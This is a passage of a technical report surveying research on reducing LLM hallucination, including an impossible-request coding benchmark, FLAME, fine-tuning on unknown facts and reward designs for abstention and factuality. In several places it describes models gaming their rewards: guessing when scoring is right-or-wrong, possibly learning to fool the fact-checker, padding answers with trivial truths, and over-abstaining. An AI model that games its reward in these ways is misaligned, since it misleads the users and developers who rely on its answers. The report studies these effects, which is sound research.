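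In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (September 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 impossible requests in six programming languages. Some requests named a fictional package, function or compiler option. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, or for two properties that contradict each other. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests, changing the impossible ones as little as they could, to catch models that refuse everything.

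They separate a hallucination from an ordinary error by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to. A loop that stops one step early is an error. An import of a module that doesn't exist is a hallucination, because no debugging will make the module appear. They then classify each hallucination in three ways:

| Question | Labels |
|---|---|
| What kind of truth does it violate? | Absolute, if it can never become true, such as a program that decides whether any program will halt; relative, if it is false today but could change, such as an unpublished package |
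| Where would it show up? | Syntactic, if the code won't parse; semantic, if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist; factual, if the code could run but a comment, name or explanation is false |
| What does the model do? | Presents the invention with confidence; voices doubt and writes the code anyway; quietly solves a different task; or produces no usable answer |

"Factual" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. It describes cases like the false comment about `fromisoformat()` in a function that works. Such cases made up 43 per cent of all hallucinations, and running the code or looking up its packages would not necessarily expose them.

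The models hallucinated on 54 per cent of the impossible requests and refused 31 per cent. In the remaining 15 per cent they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 23 per cent (MiniMax-M3) to 90 per cent (CodeLlama 7B). About two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning.

The request for `dotenv-vault-lite` misled 16 of the 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options, a TypeScript version and a tip on securing settings files. It also treated the packages as real in all 22 requests that named nonexistent npm packages or Rust crates. On Churilov's ordinary prompts, only 4.8 per cent of its package mentions were invented. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a low error rate on open questions gives little protection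 against a false premise.

Size helped much more with impossible mathematics than with invented names:

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible inventions of all kinds | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

One plausible reason is that textbooks and papers state that certain algorithms are impossible, and a larger model can learn more of those statements, but hardly anyone publishes lists of packages that do not exist. The results for gpt-oss 20B and 120B, from the same model family, fit this pattern. The larger model did slightly better on theory (26 per cent against 30) and no better on plausible inventions (80 against 79).

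The models were more likely to avoid errors when the request showed signs of a problem. They avoided the error in 86 per cent of cases when the request misspelled a real package, but wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional npm package 94 per cent of the time. Requests worded as routine work on internal documentation led to hallucinations in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 43 or 44 per cent for those worded as a learner's question or a casual one. Each task appeared in only one wording, so this comparison is between different tasks, although the order stayed the same after the researchers controlled for the type of request.

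These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to trick models. They also don't cover closed commercial models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the classifying. After the researchers reviewed the disagreements, it agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 138 responses.

The models refused solvable requests only once in 1,547 responses. This rules out the explanation that their refusal rate was low because they were holding back after already refusing too much, since they would then have refused more of the solvable requests.

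## How does the original method, FLAME, work?

FLAME trains a language model on factual answers that the model wrote itself, and then on pairs of answers in which an automatic fact-checker has picked the more accurate one. Lin and colleagues arrived at this design after an experiment in which training a model on more accurate texts made it less accurate.

### The biography experiment

The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The model's only task was writing biographies, which are easy to check because Wikipedia covers public figures well and people rarely dispute the basic facts. The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into separate claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

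The pre-trained model wrote biographies to use as training data. It wrote some from memory, with five examples in its prompt, and others with retrieval, which added ten Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The biographies written with retrieval scored 55.4, compared with 39.1 for those from memory, so they looked like better training material. The researchers collected ten biographies of each kind for 495 people, trained versions of the model on them, and had each version write about 183 other people from memory.

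| Training | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs from memory, preferring the higher FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-assisted biographies to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

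The successful DPO run followed an approach that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Each of the ten biographies of a person received a FActScore, and in every possible pair the higher-scoring one became the preferred response.

Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-assisted texts did harm because they contained facts the model had never learned. Suppose a training text gives the birthplace of an obscure engineer. The model learned nothing in pre-training that links the engineer to that town, so it has little to connect the fact to. It can still learn that biographies give a birthplace, and it will then give one for other obscure engineers, even if it never learned where they were born.

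The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The two SFT runs differ by only 2.2 points. The DPO difference is much larger, but the two DPO runs differed in more than one way. In the run that failed, every preferred text came from one source and every rejected text from another, so the model could reduce its loss by exaggerating any difference in style between them. It made about 48 claims per biography, although the retrieval-assisted texts it was supposed to resemble contained only about 35.

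### Do unknown facts teach a model to make things up?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short factual questions, such as where a place is. To find out what the model already knew, they sampled 170 answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other questions.

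The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, most of all when the training set contained many unknown facts. A simple equation describes the pattern well:

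$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the training set is unknown to the model, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy did fall by that much, from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

The damage also extended to types of questions that were not in the training set. For example, training a model on locations it didn't know could make it worse at naming founders. This supports the idea that the model learns a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

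In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. When tested on unfamiliar questions, this model's predictions shifted towards B and C, while on familiar questions it still tended to predict the correct letter. The model had learned a default answer to use when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

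The default answer can also be "I don't know". In a trivia test, Kang and colleagues used this label for unfamiliar training questions, and the model then gave the reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on how familiar the question was. For a programming question, the corresponding bad default would be a plausible function name like `parse_iso8601`, although neither study tested code.

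Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, but the model answered only 59 per cent of all questions. It therefore got about 36 of every 100 questions right, down from 43.

Other research is consistent with this. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which models trained on well-known facts were more factual than models trained on obscure ones. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 used these insights to make its instruction training match what the model had already learned. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widespread view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training and can learn only a limited amount more during fine-tuning.

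There may be a second mechanism. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the answer in unrelated contexts. A newly learned name could then turn up where it doesn't belong.

The case against training on unknown facts is therefore fairly strong for SFT, at least when the model memorises them, but weaker for DPO. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test DPO, and Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments used a different algorithm, so neither study has a result closely comparable to the drop to 23.5 in the biography experiment. Training a model only on what it knows best would also be a mistake. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on facts the model got right only some of the time led to 43.6 per cent accuracy, against 40.5 per cent for facts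 it always got right.

### The method, step by step

General assistants face a harder problem than biography writers because many requests have no factual answer. Lin and colleagues started from an ordinary training procedure for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It used SFT on 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection, followed by DPO on a further 20,000 instructions that another model had written. FLAME changes both stages:

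1. **Sort the instructions.** A model decides whether answering each instruction requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A brief history of coffee does, but a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. Of the 3,200 instructions, 1,013 counted as fact-based.
2. **Choose the answers for SFT.** For each fact-based instruction, the pre-trained model writes ten answers from memory after reading five similar instructions with their human answers. The other instructions keep their human answers. SFT then uses this mixture.
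3. **Make ordinary preference pairs.** The resulting model writes four responses to each of the 20,000 further instructions. It also rates each response from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the instruction, and the best and worst form a pair.
4. **Check the claims.** For fact-based instructions, a small model splits each response into separate claims. A retrieval system finds ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and another small model uses them to judge each claim true or false. The factuality reward is the share of claims judged true.
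5. **Make factuality pairs.** The responses with the highest and lowest factuality rewards form a second pair. If their ratings for following the instruction differ by more than half a point, the pair is discarded.
6. **Train on both kinds of pair.** The final DPO stage combines 18,603 ordinary pairs with 4,211 factuality pairs.

Suppose one history of coffee makes 20 claims and the checker accepts 14, while another makes 25 and the checker accepts 15. Their factuality rewards are 0.70 and 0.60. If the model rates them 4.0 and 4.3 for following the instruction, FLAME uses them as a factuality pair, with the first as the preferred response. If the second were rated 4.7, the gap in ratings would be too large and FLAME would drop the pair. This rule presumably keeps the factuality pairs from training the model to prefer accurate answers that are much less useful.

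The preferred response in this example still contains six claims that the checker rejected, and DPO makes those claims more likely along with the rest of the response. Later methods change the training signal. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences in preferred responses and the incorrect ones in rejected responses, while *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* replaces claim-by-claim scores with a label for whether a response is factual.

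### How good is the fact-checker?

Checking claims by hand would be slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Automatic checking makes it practical to train on thousands of responses, but it is less reliable.

Lin and colleagues tested their checker on responses in which people had already marked the errors. They ranked the responses by the number of errors the checker found and compared that ranking with the human one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was only 0.34. Checking whole sentences instead of separate claims reduced it to 0.25. A sentence can combine a correct date with a wrong place, and a single verdict can't mark one right and the other wrong.

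A weak checker can still be useful for DPO, which only requires a judgment of which of two responses is better. Researchers can also do all the checking before DPO begins. Reinforcement learning that scores new responses throughout training is more demanding, and Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive for it. They used FActScore to label a smaller set of texts, with +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each false one, and trained a reward model to predict the total.

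That reward model can hallucinate too. When Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on texts from GPT-3.5, it greatly overrated responses on unfamiliar subjects. Training it on texts from the same pre-trained model it was built on worked better. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were then also unfamiliar to the model that generated the texts, so texts on those subjects mostly had low scores, and the reward model learned to score them cautiously. The average share of true claims in biographies was 47 per cent after SFT, 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64 per cent with the second.

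### Results with the larger model

Lin and colleagues tested the new SFT data and the factuality pairs separately and together to see what each contributed. They measured FActScore on biographies, 241 fact-based instructions from the Alpaca Eval benchmark, and 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from the FAVA collection.

| SFT answers to fact-based instructions | DPO pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Eval, fact-based | FAVA |
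|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ordinary | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human | Ordinary and factuality | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Model's own | Ordinary | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| Model's own (FLAME) | Ordinary and factuality (FLAME) | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

FLAME scored about 6 or 7 points higher than ordinary training on each test. The change to SFT helped more than the factuality pairs for biographies, but the pairs helped more on the two broader tests. What the biography experiment showed about SFT may therefore matter less for general requests.

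FLAME also followed instructions about as well as the ordinary model. A version of GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to the 805 instructions in Alpaca Eval and preferred FLAME's in 51.2 per cent of cases. With this many instructions, chance alone could move the figure by a point or two, so the result is best read as a tie.

Compared with ordinary training, FLAME increased the average number of correct claims per biography from 24.6 to 25.9 and reduced the number of false ones from 35.0 to 28.5. On average, then, it did not raise its FActScore just by saying less, which a model could do, especially since Lin and colleagues left out the usual penalty for very short texts. FLAME did write less about people it had little information about. Its biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, was shorter and had fewer errors than the ordinary model's, though it still dated the 1969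 film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964.

More than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were still false. The pre-trained model, given five example biographies and no further training, scored 53.1, higher than any of the trained versions. FLAME therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost in training.

Unknown facts are probably not the only reason for the loss. After SFT on human answers, the score fell from 53.1 to 44.7, while the number of claims per biography rose from about 29 to 48. The human answers may have taught the model to write more, including claims beyond what it knew. The training was also short, at 500 steps of 32 examples. If the training run sampled its data evenly, it made little more than three passes, and in Gekhman and colleagues' tests the model had learned few unknown facts by that point. A larger model may memorise faster, so this doesn't rule out their explanation.

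FLAME did not clearly improve scores on tests with short answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the model trained with FLAME got 30.5 per cent of the questions right, the same as with ordinary training. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 69.3 to 69.1), and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (from 59.3 to 58.2). This makes sense if FLAME mainly changes which claims a model includes in a long answer, because a short answer has no room for extra claims to add or leave out, and FLAME's training supplies hardly any new facts.

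### Which parts mattered

Sorting the instructions was important for keeping the model helpful. When the researchers skipped it during SFT and mixed human and model-written answers for every instruction, the FActScore for biographies fell from 49.5 to 48.4, and the win rate against ordinary SFT fell from 51.2 to 47.6 per cent. When they skipped it during DPO, biographies became slightly more accurate, but the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8 per cent, apparently because judging stories and opinions by their agreement with Wikipedia makes a model worse at writing them.

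The same idea failed for individual sentences. Some parts of a response, such as an opening "Of course", contain nothing to check, so Lin and colleagues used a model to pick out the factual sentences and ignored the rest when calculating the reward. This reduced the FActScore for biographies from 45.0 to 42.9 and raised the number of false claims from 30.3 to 36.8, slightly more than after ordinary training. The classifier made too many mistakes. For example, it labelled "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128", in an answer about the Commodore 64 home computer, as not needing a check, so an error in a sentence like this would not lower the reward.

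Lin and colleagues kept the two rewards separate because they argued that a single score tends to neglect factuality. But they got almost the same results when they chose pairs by the sum of the two rewards, with five times the weight on factuality. The summed reward gave a FActScore of 45.1 and a win rate of 50.1 per cent, compared with 44.9 and 51.7 per cent for separate rewards. Checking the claims and giving the result enough weight seems to matter more than keeping the rewards separate.

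### Training for factuality alone

Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models for factuality alone on two tasks, writing biographies and answering questions about medical conditions. Training Llama 2 on pairs chosen using FActScore raised the share of correct claims from 70.1 to 89.5 per cent in biographies and from 63.5 to 78.3 per cent in medical answers. False claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, while correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1.

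The same kind of checker chose the training pairs and measured the results, so the model might have learned to score well with the checker without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore asked people to check a sample against Wikipedia. They found that the share of correct claims in biographies written by the older Llama 1 model rose from 58.2 to 84.6 per cent, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

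They also tried a version without any reference source. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This also worked, though less well, with 84.6 per cent of the claims in Llama 2's biographies correct.

These gains look far larger than FLAME's, but Tian and colleagues tested on well-known people, whereas Lin and colleagues included many obscure ones. When Lin and colleagues used essentially the same approach in their biography experiment, the score rose by only 3.7 points. One likely reason is that choosing among a model's own texts has the same limit as GRPO. If none of the ten biographies contains the right birthplace, the model can't learn it from any choice of pairs.

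In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training only on factuality pairs improved instruction following, but less than ordinary preference training did. In comparisons with the ordinary DPO model, the model trained only on factuality pairs won 40.8 per cent of the time, up from 27.1 per cent before any DPO. These results support only a mild version of their objection that such training harms instruction following. On style, GPT-4 judged Tian and colleagues' factuality-trained models to be less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2.

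Tian and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, and raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 74.8 to 83.1 per cent. They left open how best to combine factuality training with RLHF. FLAME offers one workable way, mixing factuality and instruction-following preference pairs in the same DPO stage.

### Beyond Wikipedia

FLAME's two rewards leave out other objectives, such as safety. Lin and colleagues were unsure whether a trade-off between the two rewards would appear in larger-scale training. All their main results come from Llama 2 and English instructions. They warned that nobody had carefully studied how well FActScore works outside biographies, and they did not know how easily a model could learn to exploit the factuality reward.

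The FLAME paper does not test the method on code, and several parts would need replacing before it could be used there. For instance, the question about parsing dates might never reach the fact-checker. In the sorting step, a model classifies questions by whether the answer needs knowledge from Wikipedia, and it could reasonably decide that this one does not, since the answer is in Python's documentation. FLAME would then treat the question like a request for a story. If the question did pass, the checker would look for evidence in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. Python 3.11 came out in October 2022, so the checker would be unlikely to find support for the correct answer's claims about that version.

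## How should the reward treat wrong answers, silence and vagueness?

FLAME compares long answers by the share of their claims that are true. For a question about a single fact, developers also have to decide what "I don't know" is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

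This beats the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent with λ at 3 and 90 per cent with λ at 9. If λ is 0, wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The reward that Yang and colleagues used for their code model works this way.

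Suppose a model names the right date-parsing call one time in five. The average reward for a guess is 0.2 when λ is 0, −0.6 when λ is 1 and −2.2 when λ is 3. Only λ = 0 encourages the model to keep producing names like `parse_iso8601`.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this arithmetic explains why models still invent facts after post-training. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on any test that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's change to a software project passes the project's tests. Developers who compete on such scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

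The paper separately explains why a model lacks the facts to begin with. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The version in which a library introduced a function is often just as arbitrary.

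Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to all penalties. Otherwise, a model that often abstains will score better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains under others.

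A threshold helps only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right, and some errors don't come from missing knowledge. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the false step in wrong solutions by two small Qwen3 models, then asked the same model about that fact in a separate question. In nearly 70 per cent of the hallucinated cases, the model now answered correctly, so it had the fact but got it wrong during a longer argument. Rewarding abstention is a poor remedy for such errors. However, the result comes from only 2,500 problems, and a larger model sorted the cases.

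Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their framework. It treats all errors as equally bad, although an invented package can do far more damage than a slightly wrong version number. It also assumes that the question determines which answer is right, but the date question has two defensible version numbers. Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, since a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing under a right-or-wrong score.

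### The hallucination tax

Kalai and colleagues rely on theory and a survey of benchmarks, but other researchers have trained models with such rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used about 40,000 competition mathematics problems to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

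The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer. Some were mathematics problems with a necessary number removed, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The trained models refused between 0 and 16 per cent of them, depending on the model and the test. Training had reduced refusal rates by 80 per cent or more in some cases, a loss that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. One problem omitted the starting number of a list of consecutive numbers. The model assumed the list had 18 numbers and confidently gave 37 as the answer.

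Replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1, reversed much of the damage. The three larger models then refused 70 to 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions, including the factual ones, although all the training was in mathematics. The smallest model hardly improved on the mathematics questions. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell slightly, but fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems.

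This reward trains a model to refuse when a question is more likely to have no answer than the model is to solve it, which is narrower than training it to know its limits. Refusal is rewarded for the request involving the nonexistent package `dotenv-vault-lite`, but a model that has forgotten a real function's name still earns 0 for refusing. With this mixture, a model that refuses everything earns 0.1 on average, so refusing is likely to earn more than attempting a problem that looks hopeless. Keeping the share of unanswerable problems small weakens this incentive. The problems must also be unanswerable, and about 13 per cent of those that Shi and colleagues checked by hand were not valid examples.

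### A separate score for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) score abstentions differently from wrong answers in *TruthRL*. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so λ is 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

GRPO shows why the middle value matters. Suppose six of a model's eight answers to the date question invent a function and two admit uncertainty. A right-or-wrong reward gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With three values, the average score is −0.75, so training makes the admissions more likely and the inventions less likely. An admission scores above the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. The 50 per cent threshold therefore applies to how often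 the model is right in its samples, and the model never has to state its confidence.

These are the averages for Llama across the four question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Training | Right, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Right, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| +1 if right, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
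| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The three-valued reward led to fewer right answers but cut wrong ones by well over half.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the threshold that each value implies, with results on CRAG for Llama with retrieval:

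| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which is also what a reward of 0 trains for. If a wrong answer counted three times as much as a right one, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so +1, +0.5 and −1 have the same effect as +1, 0 and −3. The experiment gives stronger evidence that models respond to the threshold than that 50 per cent is the right threshold.

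A model can reduce its wrong answers simply by abstaining on everything difficult. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama to say "I don't know" to questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, this model abstained 91.3 per cent of the time and got only 2.4 per cent right, compared with 83.0 per cent for Llama without this training. The model trained with the three-valued reward got 84.6 per cent right. Its reward still favoured right answers over silence, and was based on the model's current answers instead of a list made before training. Even so, on the hardest question set without retrieval, Qwen trained with the same reward abstained about 91 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7 to 5.3 per cent, and its right answers from 7.9 to 3.6 per cent.

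KnowRL, which gives partial credit for abstaining, sets the threshold at two-thirds. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-4B with KnowRL for longer led to more refusals without better accuracy. The KnowRL-trained model answered 20.8 per cent of factual questions correctly, against 28.6 per cent for the untrained model. Their own method, which penalises refusals as much as wrong answers, reached 33.2 per cent. Penalising refusals therefore works better if only right answers count, but accuracy alone is the wrong measure for a developer who has to find and undo the wrong answers.

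### Repairing preference pairs

DPO has no number for abstaining, so its treatment of silence depends on which response in each pair is the preferred one. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, uses its factuality labels to correct the pairs. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one factual, it swaps them. It then changes the loss for a pair to

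$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \gamma\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here *m* is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as in ordinary DPO. Δ*h* is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if both have the same label. In the main experiments, γ is 100. With β at 0.1, a pair has almost no further effect on ordinary DPO training by the time *m* reaches 50. In F-DPO, a pair with Δ*h* = 1 keeps nearly its full effect until *m* approaches 100, so these pairs dominate the training.

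The researchers built 45,000 pairs from a public preference collection, with labels from GPT-4o-mini and some deliberately falsified responses. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The share of Qwen3-8B's responses with noticeable factual errors fell from 42.4 to 8.4 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent after ordinary DPO. Gemma-2-2B's share rose from 9.8 to 11.6 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent after ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini also judged these results, so a model could have improved its score by learning to make errors GPT-4o-mini misses. Results on TruthfulQA are more convincing because its answers are fixed. Qwen2.5-14B's score on questions with a single correct choice rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent.

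An empty or evasive response contains nothing false, so it would presumably count as factual and be preferred to any response with made-up claims. F-DPO counters this by keeping the original preference when both responses are factual, since that preference usually favours the more useful one. This may not be quite enough, because Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop in errors, also became slightly less helpful.

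*Mask-DPO* works on sentences instead of whole responses. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\big)$$

where *M_w* adds up the changes in log-probability for the correct sentences in the preferred response, and *M_l* does the same for the false sentences in the rejected one. All other sentences drop out. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 general questions, with a specialised model labelling each sentence. On 177 questions about new topics, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2 to 77.5 per cent. The same training without the mask reached 68.4.

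They also repeated the mistake from FLAME's biography experiment by letting the model consult a document when it wrote the preferred responses but not the rejected ones. The share of correct sentences fell to 39.4 per cent, below the untrained model's score. This second result, from a different model and different questions, strengthens the case against training a model on text containing information the model has not already learned.

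Neither part of the loss discourages leaving things out. On biographies, which the training did not cover, Mask-DPO raised the FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so part of the improvement comes from saying less. A simple precaution is to pair only responses of similar length. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* for a DPO model they trained as a comparison, limiting the difference in length to 10 per cent.

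### Scoring a long answer

With long answers, a reward can count the true claims or demand that there be no false ones. VeriScore counts, checking separate claims much as FLAME does but against search results instead of Wikipedia. If *S* of *n* claims have support, then, as Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define it, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

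where *K* is the number of correct claims that a good answer in that field should contain. The second term discourages very short answers, but it invites padding. Suppose *K* is 12 and an answer about dates makes eight claims, of which six are true. It scores 0.60. If the model adds six trivial truths, such as that Python is a programming language, the score rises to 0.92 and the two false claims are still there.

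Chen and colleagues chose the stricter rule. Their reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. One contradicted claim makes the reward 0, so trivial truths can't make up for it. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on real users' questions, using Qwen3-32B as the verifier. Each question came with up to ten web pages collected in advance. Checking the whole response at once was two to four times faster than checking claims one by one.

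With the binary reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent. It fell to 51.7 per cent with a VeriScore reward and to 66.9 per cent with DPO. The paper elsewhere gives the starting rate as 61.9 per cent, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The binary reward lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, by 1.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for VeriScore. On short questions where the model could say that it didn't know, the binary reward cut wrong answers from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent.

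Under this reward, an admission of ignorance earns 1, the same as a right answer, so answering has a lower expected reward than admitting ignorance unless the model is certain. The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages it from replacing right answers with admissions. At the exact optimum, responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other. Suppose the starting model answers the date question correctly 20 per cent of the time, admits ignorance 10 per cent and invents a function 70 per cent. If the verifier catches every invention, the optimal model gives the right answer two times in three and admits ignorance one time in three. Real training can drift further, so Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent.

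The strict rule also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77 per cent of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36 per cent. But Chen and colleagues report that their models kept nearly the same number of correct claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a similar all-or-nothing reward and saw answers shrink. Their rule was harsher, because it failed a response for any unsupported sentence, even if nothing contradicted it. The harsher rule and Chen and colleagues' decision to stop training early may explain the different results.

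When Luo and colleagues trained models with each reward, the benefit depended heavily on the model. Averaged over five tests of long answers, Qwen3-8B's VeriScore barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.8 with the binary reward and to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. VeriScore also counts how much a response gets right, so these figures are consistent with a large fall in false claims. But like the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, they suggest that gains from one laboratory's setup may not carry over to another's.

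### Paying for content

A vague answer can pass every check so far. "Recent versions of Python can read ISO 8601 dates with the standard library" is true and contradicts no document, but it doesn't tell the developer which version or function to use. A reward for truth alone doesn't penalize this vagueness, so it has to reward useful information as well. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong tests have the opposite effect, pushing models to give a precise date even when they can only support "sometime in autumn".

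Wang and colleagues do this with rubrics, which are checklists of what an answer to a particular question should cover. Two large models write a checklist for each question and a third merges them. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points it covers. Once it has covered them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The full reward is

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

where *G* is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, *C* is the rubric score, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The researchers trained two models on 4,000 prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

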